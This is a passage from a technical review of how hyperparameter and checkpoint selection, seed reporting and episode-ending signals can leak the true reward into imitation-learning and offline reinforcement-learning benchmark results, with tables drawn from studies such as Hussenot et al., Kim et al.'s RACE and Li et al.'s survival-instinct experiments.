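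MAHALO's main handicap in the comparison was its data, not its tuning. The researchers gave it extra data only from a random policy, whereas its developers had also used data from partly trained policies. A full account of the search budget would not have revealed this difference. In a check on Hopper with the original dataset, MAHALO averaged 1,027 with only the random data and 3,265 with all the data.

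Shah and colleagues state that they did no extensive tuning and used nearly the same settings for every method's policy network, which makes a large difference in tuning effort less likely. However, the settings vary by environment, and some are very specific, such as a learning rate of 0.000098. This suggests that someone had searched for them earlier. Shah and colleagues do not explain in the main text where the settings came from. If they came from a published list for ordinary reinforcement learning, the earlier search probably used the true reward.

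The results of Shah and colleagues also show how readers can introduce selection when they interpret a table. Shah and colleagues tested five versions of their method and report that different versions had the highest returns on every task except Hopper. The version that learns its own cost measures was the best on the Walker robot, with a return of 2,592, but scored −269 on a lunar landing task, where the other four scored about 267. A user without the true reward would not know which version to choose. The other four versions also start from hand-written cost measures, including one for forward speed on the running robots, which is also part of the benchmark's reward. Behavioural cloning and GAIL don't receive this information. Shah and colleagues disclose the measures, and a real user might know them, but the measures give the method an advantage unrelated to its tuning budget.

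When a paper reports its search in detail, readers can estimate how much selection raised its score. Xu and colleagues tried five settings of their future-prediction component on five of their nine tasks. Averaged over those tasks, the settings scored between 89.5 and 91.7, and MIP scored 87.7. The default setting scored highest, but only 0.8 points above the average of the five, so choosing it explains little of the gain over MIP. They also gave Diffusion Policy, a rival method, the better of two action formats on each task, which is extra selection in its favour.

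Two other papers report their searches clearly. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) gives every algorithm 200 trials on every dataset, takes the configuration at the 95th percentile instead of the best one, and trains it with five seeds. Under the normal approximation, that configuration's search score is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.75 for the best of 200, so luck probably raised it less. Claeys, Kerjean and Loubes (2026), in *Buzz, Choose, Forget*, imitate the choices of real honeybees in a maze. They list the grid of values they searched and judge imitation by the number of actions that differ from the bee's, which requires no benchmark reward.

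Checklists may not reveal whether researchers chose hyperparameters using a proxy or the true reward. The checklist in *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (2022) includes an item on whether the paper specifies its hyperparameters and how the researchers chose them, and the answer is "Yes". From this, readers can learn only that the paper should contain the information.

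### What a seed count refers to

The number of seeds a paper reports may not be the number of training runs. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tests each finished model with three seeds but warns that these are not training seeds and vary only the randomness in the simulator and in the policy's choice of actions. The results for UfO are averages over 10,000 seeds, but these set the starting states of test episodes. The paper doesn't state how many times the researchers trained each method. Its standard deviations therefore describe variation between episodes, and a second training run might give a different average.

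*Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* reports 1,500 test episodes per condition on its main benchmark but only one training run. *ThinkWorld* (2026) also uses one training seed, and explains that its confidence intervals reflect only variation in evaluation. Testing a policy on more episodes gives a more precise score for that policy, but doesn't show whether training again with the same method would produce an equally good one.

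*WorldToken* (2026) measures how much success rates vary between repeated evaluations and between training seeds. It trained 50 policies, using two seeds for each of 25 combinations of training data and model size, and ran each policy through the same 1,150 episodes three times. Even with identical seeds, a policy's three success rates differed by a median of 1.4 percentage points and by as much as 4.1. Between training seeds, the median difference was 1.7% of the average success rate, but the largest was 25%. *WorldToken* therefore advises against selecting models by small differences.

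Xu and colleagues warn that they ran one of their experiments with a single seed. The experiment tested why predicting the future helps by blocking two routes through which the prediction could influence the robot's actions. Blocking the first route, so that prediction errors could not change the shared network, gave an average success rate of 73.1% over eight tasks. Blocking the second, so that the part of the network producing actions did not receive the prediction, gave 78.4%. MIP scored 73.8% and the full method 82.8%. They concluded that the first route accounts for most of the gain and that about half of the gain remains when the second is blocked.

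On the coffee-making task, however, MIP scored 30% with this seed and at least 70% with the two others. Without that task, MIP averages 80.0% and the method with the second route blocked averages 79.6%, so the blocked version no longer improves on MIP. The full method still leads with 84.6%. The single-seed results therefore support the claim that the component helps, but not the estimate of how much each route contributes.

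### What silence does and does not show

If a paper doesn't describe its tuning, readers can't tell whether the researchers tuned unfairly. The researchers may have used default settings, or tried a few values informally without keeping a record. Readers also can't estimate how much selection raised the score, or assume that there was no selection. In offline reinforcement learning, Jackson and colleagues cite earlier work on researchers who tune by running policies in the real environment and don't report it.

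Missing information about how baselines were tuned is especially hard to interpret, because baseline settings often come from earlier papers. When Eimer and colleagues compared automatic tuning with the published settings of two baselines, they found that the developers of one, IDAAC, had used 810 training runs to tune it. They could not find out how the other baseline's developers had chosen its settings. Researchers who copy either set of settings might truthfully report that they did no tuning of their own.

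Borrowed settings also carry over the criterion originally used to choose them. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026), a paper on offline reinforcement learning, takes two key settings from earlier methods and states that it did not select them using evaluation returns. One of the settings is 0.7 for walking robots and 0.9 for mazes, so someone must have chosen a value for each type of task. The statement does not cover how the earlier researchers chose the settings, so evaluation returns may still have influenced them.

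It is hard to predict which method benefits from unreported tuning. A copied score may reflect a larger search than the new method received, particularly if it comes from the paper that introduced the baseline. But Eimer and colleagues report that published hyperparameters typically don't transfer well, so copied settings can put the baseline at a disadvantage on a new task. New methods also have settings for which no earlier work suggests values, as Weihs and colleagues note about the two new settings in ADVISOR's loss. Researchers have to search for these values, so a larger recorded budget for the new method isn't by itself a sign of bias.

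## Experiments that change only the selection rule

Papers that disclose how they chose their policies rarely report what their methods would have scored under a different selection rule. Researchers can measure the effect of the selection rule by training one set of policies, choosing from it first by environment return and then by a proxy, and comparing the true scores of the chosen policies. Because both choices come from the same set, training and search budget can't explain a difference in their scores.

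The gap between the two scores measures how much the leak raises the score compared with selecting by that proxy. It corresponds to the part of the expected gain that is lost when the correlation r between proxy and return is below 1. A large gap may mean that the method is hard to tune, that the proxy is poor, or both, so a single experiment of this kind can't show whether a better proxy would close it.

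### Simulated practitioners with and without the reward

Hussenot and colleagues ran this experiment with three methods on nine simulated tasks. Five are OpenAI Gym tasks in which a robot must walk or run. The other four are Adroit tasks in which a robotic hand must turn a pen, open a door, hammer a nail or move an object to a target (the "relocate" task). The methods were behavioural cloning, an adversarial method descended from GAIL, and Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (PWIL). PWIL uses reinforcement learning, without a discriminator, to reduce an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between the learner's state-action pairs and the expert's.

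For each method and task, the researchers trained 500 policies, using 100 configurations with each of five seeds. They measured every policy's environment return and its value on each proxy 20 times during training. They then simulated practitioners who each drew 25 of the 100 configurations at random and picked the final policy that did best on one measure. Each practitioner's score was the environment return of the chosen policy. Twenty draws for each seed gave 100 simulated practitioners per measure. In a second version, practitioners could also use early stopping.

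Besides environment return, the practitioners used four kinds of measure:

- Action error is the mean squared difference between the policy's actions and the expert's in the demonstrated states. Computing it doesn't require running the policy.
- State divergence is the Wasserstein distance between the states the policy visits and the demonstrated ones. This requires running the policy, but not the reward.
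- Random network distillation trains one network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network on the expert's data. The copy tends to be less accurate on unfamiliar data, so large errors on the learner's trajectories suggest that it has strayed from what the expert did.
- Imitation return is the total of the method's own learned reward. BC has no such reward.

With oracle selection and early stopping, all three methods matched or beat the expert on almost every task. On Adroit, all three scored much lower with a proxy in place of the oracle. Hussenot and colleagues conclude that selecting by return can greatly overestimate how well a method works when no reward function is available.

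Practitioners who used state divergence to choose the method as well as its settings did much better, with an average return close to the expert's on both collections. A user who can switch methods may therefore lose little by not knowing the reward, even though the published scores of individual methods are too high. The overestimate matters more for benchmark papers, because most of them make claims about particular methods.

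State divergence was the best proxy for all three methods. Action error did worse, though selecting by it still gave at least 75% of the expert's score for some combinations of method and task. Imitation return was usually worse than action error. Random network distillation worked well on the Gym robots but less well on Adroit, perhaps because the starting states vary more there. Computing a proxy on held-out demonstrations instead of the training ones made little difference, which suggests using all the demonstrations for training.

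A proxy can also favour one method. Action error tends to make BC look good because BC trains directly on it. Practitioners who used action error to choose between methods ended up with about the same score as BC, even where another method was better.

### Settings chosen on another task

On the pen task, BC scored well above the expert under oracle selection. Hussenot and colleagues call this "an artifact of the policy selection process", because BC only tries to copy the expert. Another possible explanation is that BC averaged out the random errors of an erratic expert. A further experiment in the same study helps to separate these explanations. It simulates users who choose settings by return on one task and apply them to another. Early stopping always used state divergence, so only the source of the settings varied.

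BC scored 1.05 on the pen task with settings chosen on that task. With settings from the eight other tasks, it averaged 0.85 and never exceeded 0.91. This suggests that BC beat the pen expert only because of selection. On the hammer task, BC scored 1.24 with settings chosen on that task and averaged 1.07 with settings from other tasks. Selection explains most of BC's margin over the hammer expert, but perhaps not all of it.

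The adversarial method depended even more on where its settings came from. On relocate, it scored 0.58 with settings chosen on the same task, 0.24 with settings from Ant and 0.02 with settings from Hopper. The Hopper settings scored 1.19 on Hopper itself. The source of the settings mattered far less on HalfCheetah, where the method always scored at least 0.83.

The published results cover every pair of tasks. The averages below include only transfers between tasks in the same collection, because a sensible user would tune on a similar task.

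| Collection and method | Settings chosen on the same task | Settings chosen on another task in the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Gym, BC | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Gym, adversarial | 1.08 | 0.59 |
| Gym, PWIL | 1.11 | 0.79 |
| Adroit, BC | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Adroit, adversarial | 1.02 | 0.73 |
| Adroit, PWIL | 0.83 | 0.50 |

On Gym, the adversarial method leads BC by 0.29 when both use settings chosen on the same task, but this lead disappears when the settings come from elsewhere. On Adroit, the two methods are level with settings chosen on the same task, and BC leads with settings from elsewhere. PWIL ranks first on Gym and last on Adroit in both cases. A researcher who tuned on the test tasks would therefore recommend the adversarial method over BC for walking robots, but a user who tuned on a different robot would gain nothing on average by choosing it over BC.

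Some of the loss in the right-hand column is not leakage, because different tasks may need different settings and results vary between training runs even with the same settings. The column also overstates the loss for someone with a good proxy. Hussenot and colleagues found that choosing settings by state divergence on the target task worked better than transferring settings, even when those had been tuned on all the other tasks in the collection.

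BC settings chosen on Gym robots worked well on most Adroit tasks, scoring at least 1.00 on door and 0.82 on pen, but settings chosen on Adroit scored only 0.15 to 0.66 on the Gym robots. The paper's text has this reversed, apparently by mistake, since its labelled results match the pattern described here.

The selection rule can affect adversarial methods so strongly because good configurations can be rare. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, the best configuration on Ant had a final score of 1.10, but nine in ten scored 0.18 or less. On Humanoid, the best scored 1.02 and nine in ten scored 0.06 or less. One in twenty Ant configurations scored above 0.56, so a random search of 25 has a 72% chance of including at least one. A user with a weak proxy would still probably pick one of the many bad configurations. On Hopper, one in ten configurations scored 0.99 or more, so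 the selection rule matters less.

### New methods with their own stopping rules

Two papers that each introduced a new method also compared oracle selection with reward-free selection. Each new method includes a measure of its own progress, which gives it an advantage when the reward is hidden.

Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching*, tested four methods that learn from recordings of states without actions. Their own method, SOIL-TDM, trains a policy so that the probability distribution of its state sequences matches the expert's, by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. It estimates every term of this divergence during training, so the user can keep the checkpoint with the lowest estimate. The other three methods were OPOLO and f-IRL, which the paper classes as adversarial, and FORM, which is closely related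 to SOIL-TDM. FORM rewards changes of state that are more probable for the expert than for the current policy.

The tests used five simulated robots, three training runs per method and ten test episodes per run. In one condition, Boborzi and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest true reward from each run. In the other, they selected checkpoints without using the true reward, with a different rule for each method. For FORM, they used its own estimated reward, and for f-IRL, they used the lowest estimated divergence between the learner's and the expert's states. For OPOLO, they tried the lowest policy loss (the quantity that training reduces) as one rule and the highest learned reward over ten consecutive epochs (rounds of training) as another.

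When checkpoints were selected without the true reward, SOIL-TDM matched or beat every rival except on Humanoid with two or four expert trajectories and on Walker2D with two. The scores of OPOLO and f-IRL became erratic. FORM's scores were steadier but generally lower with only one or two trajectories. When the true reward was used for selection, Boborzi and colleagues claim only that SOIL-TDM was competitive with its rivals or better. They don't list the individual changes in rank. Their results suggest that the adversarial runs often contained good checkpoints that the reward-free rules did not select.

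This comparison can't separate the quality of SOIL-TDM's policies from the quality of its stopping rule. A reliable stopping rule helps users, so it can reasonably count in the method's favour. But users of OPOLO or f-IRL could also choose checkpoints by state divergence, which needs no reward and doesn't depend on the method. Applying one such rule to all four methods would have shown how much of SOIL-TDM's lead came from its policies.

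The reward-free condition also covers only the choice of checkpoint. SOIL-TDM's discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, was 0.7 for two robots and 0.9 for the other three, and the paper doesn't explain how these values were chosen. It used the official default settings for OPOLO and f-IRL. No official code was available for FORM, so the paper used its own implementation and tried several settings for one of FORM's parameters. The true reward may therefore have influenced some hyperparameters even in the reward-free condition.

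*Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (Chiang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "blind model selection" for choosing a checkpoint without the true reward. The paper's method, TDIL, learns from a single expert trajectory. It trains a network to predict whether one state can follow another in a single step, then rewards the policy for reaching states that can lead to an expert state in one step. The network becomes stricter as it improves, so the total of this reward can fall while the policy gets better. Chiang and colleagues therefore divide the policy's total by the expert's total under the same network and keep the checkpoint with the highest ratio.

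The paper selected PWIL checkpoints by Wasserstein distance and the other rivals' checkpoints by lowest policy loss. It then gave each rival the better of this checkpoint and the last one. That choice requires the true return, so the rivals' blind scores are slightly inflated. The paper reports the oracle returns and the average proportion lost under blind selection. Reducing the oracle returns by that proportion gives the approximate blind returns shown after the arrows below. CFIL is another recent adversarial method, and the TDIL column is for a version that adds a behavioural cloning term.

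| Robot | f-IRL | PWIL | CFIL | TDIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 14,560 → 10,600 | 11,460 → 9,500 | 13,636 → 12,700 | 15,666 → 15,400 |
| Hopper | 3,693 → 2,500 | 3,849 → 2,700 | 4,131 → 4,000 | 4,115 → 4,000 |
| Ant | 5,597 → 4,600 | 5,579 → 4,900 | 5,812 → 5,600 | 6,434 → 6,200 |
| Humanoid | not tested | 5,499 → 4,500 | 5,354 → 5,200 | 5,758 → 5,500 |
| Walker2d | 4,746 → 400 | 3,391 → 1,900 | 2,402 → 1,200 | 6,312 → 6,100 |

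TDIL is first or practically tied for first under both rules, so oracle selection did not create its lead. The order of the other three methods changes on every robot except Hopper. On Walker2d, f-IRL falls from best of the three under oracle selection to worst under blind selection, where its return is 92% lower, and TDIL's lead over the next-best method grows from about 1,600 to about 4,300. Some of the other changes in order are between methods that were already close, and the drops in return varied a lot between runs.

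As with SOIL-TDM, TDIL's wider lead depends partly on the stopping rules used for the competing methods. Policy loss is a questionable way to choose checkpoints in adversarial training because the target keeps moving, and the original papers on those methods had not proposed it. Also, only the checkpoints were chosen without ground-truth reward. For another version of TDIL, Chiang and colleagues used a grid search to set the balance between two reward terms, and they report the search results as environment returns. This probably mattered little, since they found that any value from 0.1 to 0.9 gave expert-level performance.

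### Choosing robot checkpoints without trials

Researchers who train physical robots with methods based on behavioural cloning would also like to choose checkpoints from recordings alone. The usual candidate is validation loss, the training objective computed on held-out demonstrations.

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared six methods on their benchmark, robomimic. In simulation, they tested each checkpoint with 50 trials and reported the highest success rate of each run. When they instead selected either the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss or the last checkpoint, the success rate was between 10% and 100% lower in relative terms.

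Choosing checkpoints by lowest validation loss still gave poor policies when Mandlekar and colleagues held out 30% of the demonstrations instead of 10%. On a task that involves placing a square nut on a rod, the best checkpoints succeeded in 80.7% of trials, while those with the lowest validation loss succeeded in 2.7%. On a task in which two arms pass a hammer between them, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. Validation loss was lowest after 100 to 300 of the 2,000 training epochs, but success kept rising long afterwards.

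The best checkpoints' advantage is partly luck. If the true success rate is 80%, the highest of about 40 independent evaluations would overstate it by about 12 points on average. Luck could explain much of a small gap between the best checkpoint and the last, but not the fall from 80.7% to 2.7%. Mandlekar and colleagues used the last checkpoint on their physical robot, where testing every one was impractical.

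The RACE criterion of Kim and colleagues also uses only recordings, but it scores errors differently. At each moment in a successful trajectory, it compares the policy's predicted actions with the recorded ones. It measures how much the recorded actions vary in similar situations and gives any prediction within that range a score of 1. Beyond the range, the score falls exponentially towards 0. RACE then averages the running product of these scores over the trajectory.

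The multiplication makes early errors count for more. Suppose a trajectory has ten steps, and the policy gets a mark of 0.5 on one step and 1 on the rest. The plain average is 0.95 wherever the error occurs. With the running product, the score is 0.55 if the error occurs at the second step and 0.90 if it occurs at the ninth. The reasoning is that after a serious early error, the robot would no longer be in the situations that the rest of the recording shows.

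Kim and colleagues tested RACE on eight simulated two-armed tasks, with 10 training runs per task and 12 checkpoints per run. They measured each checkpoint's true success rate with 200 trials. They define regret as the difference in success rate between the best checkpoint and the chosen one, divided by the difference between the best and the worst. Oracle selection has zero regret by definition, so a proxy's regret directly measures the leak. They also replaced the held-out demonstrations with successful trajectories from another trained policy, with and without added noise. The off-manifold norm in the table measures how far a predicted action lies from any combination of the expert's actions in similar states.

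| Criterion | Runs in which it picked the best checkpoint (demonstrations) | Regret, demonstrations | Regret, policy trajectories | Regret, noisy policy trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 44% | 0.082 | 0.113 | 0.081 |
| Off-manifold norm | 25% | 0.146 | 0.164 | 0.276 |
| Validation loss | 31% | 0.238 | 0.402 | 0.613 |
| Squared prediction error | 0% | 0.495 | 0.480 | 0.288 |

With demonstrations as the reference, the leak is 0.495 if the alternative selection rule is squared prediction error and 0.082 if it is RACE. Both figures come from the same policies, so about five sixths of the apparent leak under squared prediction error was due to the weaker proxy. The comparison with validation loss is less certain, because the 95% interval for its leak runs from 0.030 to 0.504, which includes RACE's 0.082. The other two reference sets also require somebody to judge which policy trajectories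 succeeded, so only the demonstration columns fit a setting with no reward information.

The true reward may also have leaked into RACE's own settings. With settings adapted to each task, RACE's average correlation with true success was 0.80 and its regret was 0.090, which match the main results. With one set of settings for all tasks, the correlation fell to 0.69 and the regret rose to 0.135. Kim and colleagues don't explain how they chose the task-specific settings. If they picked the ones that best matched the measured success rates, a user with a new task couldn't do the same, and 0.135 would be the fairer estimate of regret. That is still lower than the off-manifold norm's average of 0.195 over the three reference sets. When policy trajectories serve as the reference, two of the tasks have almost identical detailed results. This may be a copying error, so the figures in that column need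 some caution.

Kim and colleagues ran 1,800 trials on physical robots, covering two kinds of policy, three tasks for each and ten checkpoints per task. RACE's rankings agreed with measured success for both kinds. Validation loss and squared prediction error tended to rank the smaller policy's checkpoints in reverse, but they were moderately useful for the other policy, a large pretrained model. With 30 trials per checkpoint, a measured success rate has a standard error of up to nine percentage points, so the true order of checkpoints with similar success rates is uncertain.

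Recordings of success may also lack the situations in which a policy fails. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) compared the prediction errors of 82 trained policies with the results of 930 trials in which a low-cost arm had to put a ball in a basket. The policies were of four types, trained on between 12 and 200 demonstrations. Within each type, policies with lower error on held-out demonstrations succeeded more often, but only because error and success rate both improved with more training data. Among policies of the same type trained on the same demonstrations, the error did not usefully predict which would succeed more often.

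Across types, lower error tended to go with lower success. Cowling trained one type, Diffusion Policy, both on the full recordings and on recordings without the idle period at the start, and ranked the two versions separately. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success across the resulting five groups was +0.90. Diffusion Policy trained on the full recordings had the lowest error and succeeded in three of 110 trials. Part of this pattern arises because Cowling scored some types on predictions further into the future, which are harder. But SmolVLA and π0.5, which were scored over the same period, had nearly equal errors with 200 demonstrations and success rates of 38% and 73%.

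Most of that difference came from trials in which the arm never moved. This happened in 47% of SmolVLA's trials overall and in 96% of trials with Diffusion Policy trained on the full recordings. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the human operator always moved the arm. When Cowling counted only the trials in which SmolVLA moved the arm, its error predicted success well, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

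RACE also scores predictions on recorded successes, so it could miss the same failure. State divergence would probably detect it, since an arm that stays at rest visits almost none of the demonstrated states, but measuring it requires running the policy. In a simulator, this takes little effort and still needs no reward. On a physical robot, somebody would have to supervise the trials and could usually count the successes at the same time, so state divergence would save much less effort.

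## Reward information in episode endings, and tests with a constant reward

Even if researchers never select policies by the true reward, the simulator may reveal part of it through how episodes end. On Hopper, an episode stops when the robot's body drops too low or tilts too far, or a joint moves too fast. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the benchmark's reward as 1 point for every step the robot stays up, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Staying up longer therefore usually means a higher return, and a learner can tell when an episode stops without seeing the reward.

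Five of the ten tasks in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* have this property: Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid and the pen task, which ends when the hand drops the pen. HalfCheetah is a useful comparison because its episodes always last 1,000 steps.

Behavioural cloning does not use episode endings, but adversarial methods sum a learned reward over each episode, so episode length affects what they learn. Termination leakage can therefore distort comparisons between the two even when neither is tuned.

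### How the sign of the reward affects episode length

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces two small tasks that isolate the effect. In both, the learner moves back and forth between two states for up to ten steps and can end the episode early from the second state. Every step earns +1 in the first task and −1 in the second.

| Behaviour | Return with +1 per step | Return with −1 per step |
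|---|---|---|
| Leave at the first opportunity | 2 | −2 |
| Stay for all ten steps | 10 | −10 |

A constant reward does not distinguish between better and worse states or actions, but its sign still determines the best policy. The learner receives nothing after an episode ends, which is equivalent to a reward of zero. The best policy therefore prolongs the episode if the constant is positive and ends it as soon as possible if the constant is negative.

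The same applies to the formulas that turn the discriminator's output D into a reward. The third formula below comes from AIRL, an adversarial method related to GAIL.

| Formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Towards long episodes |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | Towards short episodes |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Depends on D |

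The AIRL reward formula can give positive or negative values, but it is still biased early in training. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that a discriminator can easily tell an untrained policy from the expert. D is then low and the reward mostly negative, so the learner often starts by ending episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of GAIL on their two tasks with mostly default settings and 15 seeds. Two implementations matched the expert when each step earned +1 and did worse than a random policy when it earned −1. The third did the opposite. All three had demonstrations from an optimal expert in both tasks, so they could have learned when to stop. Someone who tested only on the +1 task would have concluded that the first two imitate the expert perfectly.

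A positive reward can also make a learner avoid finishing a task. Kostrikov and colleagues describe an expert that goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. Suppose the learner goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and then to the goal. The move from state 1 to state 2 makes up half of the learner's moves and half of the expert's, so the best discriminator gives it D = 0.5. The move to the goal makes up a quarter of the learner's moves and half of the expert's, so it gets D = 2/3. The expert never moves back to state 1, so the backward move gets D = 0.

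With −log(1 − D), the three rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The learner earns more by looping, even though the discriminator correctly classifies the backward move as one the expert would never make.

On Hopper, the same bias helps. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the trained discriminator with one that always outputs 0.5, which gives a constant reward of 0.69 per step. Without any demonstrations, the learner reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's. A robot that just stood upright for 1,000 steps would earn about as much from the benchmark's survival points. The learner also beat behavioural cloning, although the cloned policies had trained on only every 20th step of the demonstrations, a common way of making the task harder.

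### The absorbing-state correction

The method that Kostrikov and colleagues propose, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), replaces the implicit zero after an ending with a learned reward. It does this in four steps:

1. Add one extra number to every state. It is 0 for ordinary states and 1 for an artificial "absorbing" state, whose other entries are all 0.
2. Whenever an expert or learner episode reaches a terminal state, add a move into the absorbing state and a move from the absorbing state to itself.
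3. Train the discriminator on these added moves along with the others, so that it also estimates whether having ended is typical of the expert.
4. Train the policy as if the learner stayed in the absorbing state forever and kept collecting its learned reward.

If r is the reward in the absorbing state and γ is the discount factor, the return from the last ordinary step is its own reward plus γr/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the second term is 99r, so any error in r is multiplied by 99. Kostrikov and colleagues found that using this formula directly was much less stable than estimating the value step by step with the reinforcement learning algorithm.

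The correction removes the advantage of a constant reward. Suppose every step earns 1 and γ is 0.99. A robot that falls after 100 steps collects a discounted total of 63.4, while one that never falls collects 100. If the absorbing state also earns 1, the fallen robot collects another 36.6, so both totals are 100.

A corrected learner can still learn to avoid falling. If the expert never falls, its demonstrations contain no absorbing states, so the discriminator associates these states with the learner and gives them a low reward. Unlike leaked reward information, this information comes from the demonstrations, which a real user has.

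Kostrikov and colleagues tested DAC on two simulated robot-arm tasks that should be finished quickly: reaching a block, and pushing one block next to another. They gave the learner 600 human demonstrations. With the reward −log(1 − D) and no correction, it failed completely, while DAC quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators.

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* compared the reward formulas with and without the correction on its five variable-length tasks. The formula −log(1 − D) did much better than the others without the correction, but this advantage disappeared with it. The paper therefore attributes much of the learning seen without the correction to the reward's bias.

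The correction also changed which formula looked best. With absorbing states, the AIRL formula performed best on every task with computer-generated demonstrations, and log D was only slightly behind. −log(1 − D) did worse on Humanoid and the pen task, though it remained the best for human demonstrations. Researchers using a benchmark without the correction could therefore prefer a formula for a reason unrelated to imitation.

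### Choosing the formula by return

Tuning can make termination leakage worse. Kostrikov and colleagues note that choosing a suitable reward formula requires some knowledge of the true reward. A researcher without that knowledge can get it by trying both −log(1 − D) and log D and keeping the one with the higher environment return. This would probably select the formula that rewards survival on Hopper and reject it on the robot-arm tasks.

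This is oracle selection with a search budget of two. It would barely change a count of configurations, and retraining with fresh seeds wouldn't reveal it, because the chosen sign helps with every seed. The same applies to turning the absorbing-state correction on or off according to return.

A user can choose a sign without leakage. If their recordings show a robot that never falls, or they know that falling is bad, they can reasonably choose a formula that rewards survival. A paper can state this knowledge about the task and give it to every method that can use it. The choice becomes a problem when users can learn which sign to use only from the benchmark's score, or when one method gets the helpful sign and its rival doesn't.

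### Training on zero, constant and random rewards

Researchers can test how much a benchmark depends on its reward by replacing the reward with an uninformative one. The largest tests of this kind come from offline reinforcement learning, whose public datasets imitation learning researchers also use.

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) looked for tasks on which a learned reward would matter. They trained policies on 17 D4RL datasets using the true reward, a constant equal to its average over the dataset, or a reward of zero. The table shows returns for one algorithm, advantage-weighted regression, with three seeds per condition. The Hopper and HalfCheetah rows each average results over five datasets.

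| Task | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 703 | 737 | 592 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,877 | 1,757 | 1,747 | −286 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |
| Merging traffic | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |

On Hopper, the constant reward did slightly better than the true reward. In the mazes and the traffic task, both uninformative rewards did far worse than the true one. The maze recordings contain journeys to many destinations, so a learner needs the reward to know which one is the goal.

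The difference between the constant and zero columns shows the effect of episode endings. Advantage-weighted regression copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those followed by higher returns than expected. If every reward is zero, all the weights are equal and the algorithm is exactly behavioural cloning. If every reward is the same positive constant, actions from longer episodes get more weight. Shin and colleagues therefore warn that a terminal state "will leak information".

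In their experiments, a constant reward beat a zero reward on all five Hopper datasets, by 24% on average. On HalfCheetah, where all episodes have the same length, it did better on three of five datasets, and the averages were almost equal. The differences on individual datasets are uncertain with three seeds, but the contrast between the two robots fits this explanation.

Li and colleagues tested the idea more widely, with five algorithms and about 16,000 trained policies. They replaced the true reward with zero, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with its negative. The table gives the average episode length on one Hopper dataset, where episodes can last at most 1,000 steps. Episodes in the dataset averaged 457 steps, and behavioural cloning averaged 541.

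| Algorithm | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| PSPI | 907 | 898 | 993 | 908 |
| IQL | 571 | 539 | 595 | 631 |
| CQL | 851 | 595 | 447 | 962 |
| Decision Transformer | 630 | 641 | 639 | 633 |

On this dataset, the normalised score is almost proportional to episode length, so these policies also scored well on the benchmark. CQL scored 89.0 with the negated reward and 85.0 with the true one, on a scale where the expert scores 100.

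Li and colleagues explain this by pessimism, a common feature of offline algorithms. Such an algorithm can't try actions that the data don't cover, so it treats them as bad. The learned policy then tends to stay in recorded situations for as long as possible. For the runs with replaced rewards, they had deleted the moves in which the robot falls, so a policy could stay within the data only by staying upright. They call this tendency a "survival instinct" and prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm has it under certain conditions.

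The effect depends on both the data and the algorithm. On a similar dataset for the Walker2d robot, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward but at most 14.5 with the replacements, while ATAC's policies kept the robot from falling for nearly the full 1,000 steps with every reward. On the matching HalfCheetah dataset, CQL's score fell from 57.2 to about 43 with all three replacements. The true reward again mattered more on datasets recorded from several policies, where a policy could stay within the data in many ways.

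Li and colleagues' control runs also used oracle selection. For each dataset and replacement reward, they tried up to four levels of pessimism for the algorithm and chose the one with the best true score. They then trained ten new seeds, which removes most of the luck from the results. In one case, the return fell from 101.1 in tuning to 58.8 on the new seeds. But the level of pessimism was still chosen using the true reward, so their results show how well a pessimistic algorithm can do with a wrong reward when it is tuned using the true one. A user without the true reward may not be able to do as well.

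### What a control says about a benchmark and a method

If a constant reward scores as well as the true one, a high score on that benchmark is not evidence that a method has learned a good reward. Shin and colleagues' own method, for example, learns a reward from comparisons between recorded clips, and they simulated those comparisons using the true return. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and training on the true reward scores 100, its best version scored 93.6 on one Hopper dataset, while a constant reward scored 103.6.

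In the medium maze, the same version scored 86.4 and the constant reward scored −16, so there the learned reward clearly supplied information. When a constant reward succeeds on a task, that task can't be used to distinguish a good learned reward from a trivial one. To find out whether a method learns a good reward, researchers need tasks on which a constant reward fails. Shin and colleagues kept five of their 17 tasks for this purpose.

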